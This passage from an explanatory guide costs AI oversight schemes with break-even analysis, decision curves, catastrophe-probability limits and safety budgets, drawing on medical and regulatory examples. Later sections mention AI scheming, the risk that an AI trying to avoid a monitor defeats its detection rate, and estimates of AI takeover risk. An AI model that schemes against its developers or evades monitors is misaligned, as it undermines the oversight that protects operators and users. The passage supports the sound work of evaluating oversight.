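| 6 | 6,000 | 7,765 | **4,265** |
| 20 | 20,000 | 9,165 | **7,065** |
| 60 | 60,000 | **13,165** | 15,065 |

An organisation that believes a miss costs between 5 and 30 hours can choose B without settling on a figure. Halving the base rate would raise the lower limit from 3.8 hours to 7.2, because there would be fewer hits to offset the same false alarms and checks. The upper limit would stay at 41 hours, because the costs of false alarms and checks are the same for both schemes and cancel out.

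Lijo applies the same method to AI assistance, dividing the time a tool saves by the extra errors it lets through. In one published experiment, consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen because the model handled it badly. They finished 11.5 minutes sooner on average than consultants without it, but their answers were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. Using the model was therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer was less harmful than losing about 47 minutes of work.

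Governments use break-even analysis for regulations whose benefits are hard to price. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) discusses a US rule requiring rear-view cameras in new vehicles. The Department of Transportation expected the rule to cost $546 million to $620 million and to bring measurable benefits of $265 million to $396 million. To break even, the unmeasured benefits, such as sparing parents the anguish of having killed their own child, would have to be worth between $150 million and $355 million. The department approved the rule without doing this calculation formally.

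A break-even value is of little use if nobody can tell which side of it the truth lies on. Sunstein suggests three ways to find out, all of which work for AI oversight:

- Find a bound. If restoring a backup alone takes five hours, a miss costs more than 3.8 hours, and B is better than no oversight whatever else a miss costs.
- Compare the harm with one that already has a price. A company might know what its last accidental deletion cost, and whether a typical miss would be better or worse.
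- If neither is possible, state the condition. "B is cheapest if a miss costs between 3.8 and 41 hours" is a usable result, and it tells the organisation what to investigate next.

The base rate has a break-even value too. If a miss costs 6 hours, B is worthwhile when more than about 1 in 1,650 actions is harmful. An organisation that wanted to drop B would need evidence that the rate was lower. Lijo gives a standard rule that auditors must check about 3/*q* cases and find no failures to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below *q*. Here they would have to check about 5,000 randomly chosen actions and be able to recognise every harmful one. Even if only 1 in 10,000 actions were harmful, they would have about a 40% chance of finding one, and the audit would then not provide the evidence needed.

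The cost of a miss may differ between schemes, although the calculations so far treat it as fixed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models one reason for this. If mistakes do not build on one another, the cheapest policy in its model is to review every action when the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of a review, and to review nothing otherwise. If later actions build on unreviewed mistakes, the harm per action rises as people review less. In one example, the initial expected harm was a third of the cost of a review, but the cheapest policy was to review about a fifth of actions. A cost of 6 hours per miss, measured while a scheme was running, may therefore be too low for estimating the cost of no oversight.

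### Decision curve analysis

Medical researchers use a related method when patients and doctors disagree about how bad a missed disease is. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in *Decision curve analysis* (2006) to compare prediction models over a range of intervention thresholds without separate data on every cost.

The method relies on the fact that a threshold implies a ratio of costs. Suppose a doctor would perform at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. The threshold is then 10%, and missing a cancer is nine times as bad as performing an unnecessary biopsy. In general, at a threshold *t*, one false alarm cancels out *t*/(1 − *t*) hits. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, give the resulting formula, where *n* is the number of cases:

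net benefit = hits/*n* − (false alarms/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Suppose 10 men in 100 have a dangerous cancer, and a test detects 40% of the cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. It produces 4 hits and 9 false alarms. At a threshold of 10%, the 9 false alarms cancel out 1 hit, so the net benefit is 3 per 100 men, equivalent to finding 3 cancers with no unnecessary biopsies. Biopsying everyone gives 10 hits and 90 false alarms, for a net benefit of zero.

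A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. The table gives the net benefit per million actions of schemes A and B at some thresholds, with each monitor's alarms held fixed.

| Threshold | Scheme A | Scheme B | Never intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 799 | 699 | 0 |
| 5% | 374 | 274 | 0 |
| 8% | 31 | −69 | 0 |
| 10% | −210 | −310 | 0 |

A's net benefit reaches zero when the threshold *t* equals the share of its alarms that are true, which is 900/(900 + 9,990), or about 8.3%. Net benefit is positive when hits divided by false alarms exceeds *t*/(1 − *t*). The first ratio is the odds that an alarm is true, and the second is the odds at the threshold, so the two are equal when the share of true alarms equals *t*.

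Like the equivalent cost table described earlier, a decision curve ranks schemes correctly only if they use the same response. A has a higher net benefit than B at every threshold in the table, although B saves far more time overall. At their own thresholds of 14.3% and 2.9%, A's net benefit is −765 hits and B's is 497. Each hit saves 1 hour under A and 5.5 hours under B, so A loses 765 hours and B gains 2,735, before subtracting the 1,000 hours of checking.

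The formula also leaves out running costs. To include them, Vickers and colleagues ask how many cases, at most, it would be worth checking with a perfect test to find one case of disease, then subtract one divided by that number from the net benefit. With B, checking 5,500 actions costs as much as one hit saves, so the deduction is 1/5,500 per action, or 182 hits per million actions.

They also warn against choosing a threshold because a model does well there. The evaluator should first decide which thresholds are reasonable, given the harms, and then see which option has the highest net benefit across that range. In the prostate example, they consider only thresholds up to 20%, because they think it would be unreasonable to demand a greater risk before agreeing to a biopsy.

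The range of thresholds over which performance is averaged can reverse a ranking. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, compared four models that predict breast cancer, for deciding who should take a preventive drug. Published guidelines put the risk threshold for taking the drug anywhere from 1.66% to 3%. A model tuned for a threshold of 2% had the worst average performance over all possible thresholds but the best within that range.

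Flores and colleagues average the losses across the range to produce a single score. That score has a clear meaning only if an intervention costs the same for hits and false alarms, which is far from true of scheme A, where a hit takes 30 times as long as a false alarm. They also treat fixed review capacity as a separate problem. If reviewers can open only 200 alarms a day, the cutoff depends on that limit, and the evaluator should compare how many harmful actions each monitor ranks in its top 200.

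### Hits that prevent later harm

Stopping a harmful action may reveal a flaw that would have caused more harm later. Suppose a hit costs $200, and one hit in 20 leads to a fix that prevents another $10,000 miss. The average benefit per hit is $500, so the net cost of a hit is −$300. Counting this benefit lowers the intervention threshold for the database command only slightly, from 0.102% to 0.097%, but it could matter much more when choosing a scheme.

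A's five-hour investigations would probably reveal more than B's half-hour reviews. If each miss counts as 6 hours, A's total is 3,500 hours higher than B's. To make up the difference, A's investigations would have to prevent about 583 more misses than B's reviews do. An engineer who knows the system can judge whether that is plausible more easily than they can guess the value of the learning from each hit.

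The evaluator should count the benefit of a fix only once. If the evaluation covers a year and a fix in March reduces harmful actions from April onwards, the lower count already includes the benefit, so the evaluator should not also subtract it from the cost of a hit. A separate credit makes sense for harm prevented after the evaluation period ends, but it should cover only what the organisation would not have learned anyway. If users would have reported the action a week later had it been missed, the hit brought the fix forward by only a week.

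Evaluators usually learn less from the tenth hit of the same kind than from the first, so it is safer to record the total value of information on a single line than to assign a fixed amount to each hit. Some of that value comes from better decisions about other risks. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* gives the example of learning how likely an AI system is to be scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. Better evidence on this helps a developer decide how much delay or lost usefulness to accept for safety.

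### Catastrophic misses

For some misses, any cost figure would be arbitrary. An organisation can instead set a limit on the probability of a catastrophe, reject every scheme that exceeds it, and choose the remaining scheme with the lowest cost.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 harmful actions would cause a catastrophe if missed, and the organisation will accept at most a 1.5% chance of a catastrophe per million actions. The chance is about 9.5% with no oversight, about 2% with B, which misses 200 harmful actions, and about 1% with A, which misses 100. Only A meets the limit, though it takes 3,500 more hours than B. If the organisation could combine A's monitor with B's response, it would meet the limit with only 3,715 hours.

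A limit still implies a value for preventing a catastrophe. If an organisation can have only A or B and picks A, it spends 3,500 hours to reduce the expected number of catastrophes by 0.01. It is acting as if preventing one catastrophe were worth at least 350,000 hours. If that figure looks absurdly high or low, this suggests that the limit is in the wrong place.

The larger difficulty is knowing whether a scheme meets the limit. By the 3/*q* rule, it would take about 200 million actions without a catastrophe to show from experience alone that the chance is below 1.5% per million actions. The detection rate for ordinary mistakes may also be far too high for an AI that is trying to avoid the monitor. Tests with deliberately harmful models can help correct for this. For such cases, Redwood Research has used the probability of catastrophe if the model is scheming, which avoids having to estimate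 how likely scheming is.

Redwood Research is sceptical that governments will set such limits for AI companies. In principle, a rule capping the annual risk of AI takeover would lead companies to reduce risk efficiently. But the post predicts that companies will impose risks of around 10% or 20% a year, which regulators would consider far too high if they believed the figures. A company that reported a risk below the legal limit would probably have assessed it inaccurately. This prediction is one researcher's judgement, but under any limit, a company under pressure to comply can adjust its risk estimate instead of its scheme.

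### Whether to put a number on everything

Lee and colleagues warned that trying to quantify every factor usually produces misleading results. They recommended judging relative sizes instead, because some factors cannot be expressed as money and probabilities.

Sunstein accepts that money cannot capture what people value about dignity or privacy. But an agency spends a particular amount to protect them whether or not it makes the trade-off explicit. Similarly, an evaluator who leaves the cost of a hit out of the total has assumed it is zero. Relative scores do not avoid the problem either, since Lee and colleagues scored gaining administrator access as 50 times as damaging as a probe.

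The warning is still a good reason not to trust exact totals, since B's 4,265 hours depend on a guess about misses. The evaluator can also use break-even analysis to show how much a harm matters when it has not been converted into hours. Suppose B's reviewers sometimes have to read customers' private messages. B saves 1,735 hours compared with no oversight, so the loss of privacy would change the decision only if avoiding it were worth more than 1,735 hours. The evaluator can report how many messages reviewers read and leave that judgement to whoever is responsible for it.

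### Who pays

As with permission prompts, the people who bear the costs of oversight may not be the ones who benefit. Suppose customers bear half the cost of each miss in the example, leaving the operator with 3 hours per miss. The operator would then choose no oversight, which costs it 3,000 hours, over B, which costs it 3,665. But B saves 1,735 hours compared with no oversight when everyone's costs are counted. The evaluator should therefore split each cost among the operator, its users and other people before adding them up.

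A developer may also decide in advance how much it will sacrifice for safety. A budget of 3,200 hours for oversight would rule out A, which takes 7,165 hours before counting misses. It would allow B, at 3,065 hours, or A's monitor with B's response, at 3,115. The combination is the better choice because its extra 50 hours prevent 100 more misses.

Redwood Research argues that a fixed budget describes developers' choices well in two situations. In the first, the developer shares the safety advocate's beliefs and values but faces outside pressure, such as a competitor close behind. In the second, the developer cares less about the risk but will make concessions up to some total limit, and lets people who understand the risk choose the measures. In both situations, a scheme that uses less of the budget leaves more for other safety measures.

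The budget model works badly when the pressure comes from regulators, the public or staff who have different beliefs about what is safe, because the developer then chooses whatever satisfies them. A regulator that wanted visible thoroughness might require a five-hour investigation after every hit, which would turn the combined scheme back into A. A cost table can show that this is a poor use of 4,050 hours, but the regulator may care more about whether outsiders can verify the investigations.

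### Errors to look for

| Error | Common sign |
|---|---|
| Counting a benefit twice | The scheme appears to save more than the entire cost of no oversight, with no later benefits listed |
| Using the test set's base rate | The evaluation predicts far more hits than the team records in real use |
| Treating elapsed time as labour | The hours charged to cases exceed the hours staff worked |
| Using one response price for unlike interventions | An automatic block and a full investigation have the same cost |

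### A reporting table

The table below shows the full comparison of A and B. Costs are in staff-hours over a period of 1,000,000 actions, with a base rate of 1 in 1,000. A real report should also give the source of each cost, its range and who bears it.

| | No oversight | Scheme A | Scheme B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 0 | 900 | 800 |
| Misses | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |
| False alarms | 0 | 9,990 | 9,990 |
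| Correct passes | 999,000 | 989,010 | 989,010 |
| Hours per hit | – | 5 | 0.5 |
| Hours per miss (assumed) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Hours per false alarm | – | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Hours per correct pass, apart from checking | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hours per check, for every action | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| **Total hours** | **6,000** | **7,765** | **4,265** |
| Total if false alarms take 20 minutes | 6,000 | 9,430 | 5,930 |
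| Cheapest if a miss costs | Under 3.8 hours | Over 41 hours | 3.8 to 41 hours |
| Chance of a catastrophic miss (assumed) | 9.5% | 1% | 2% |
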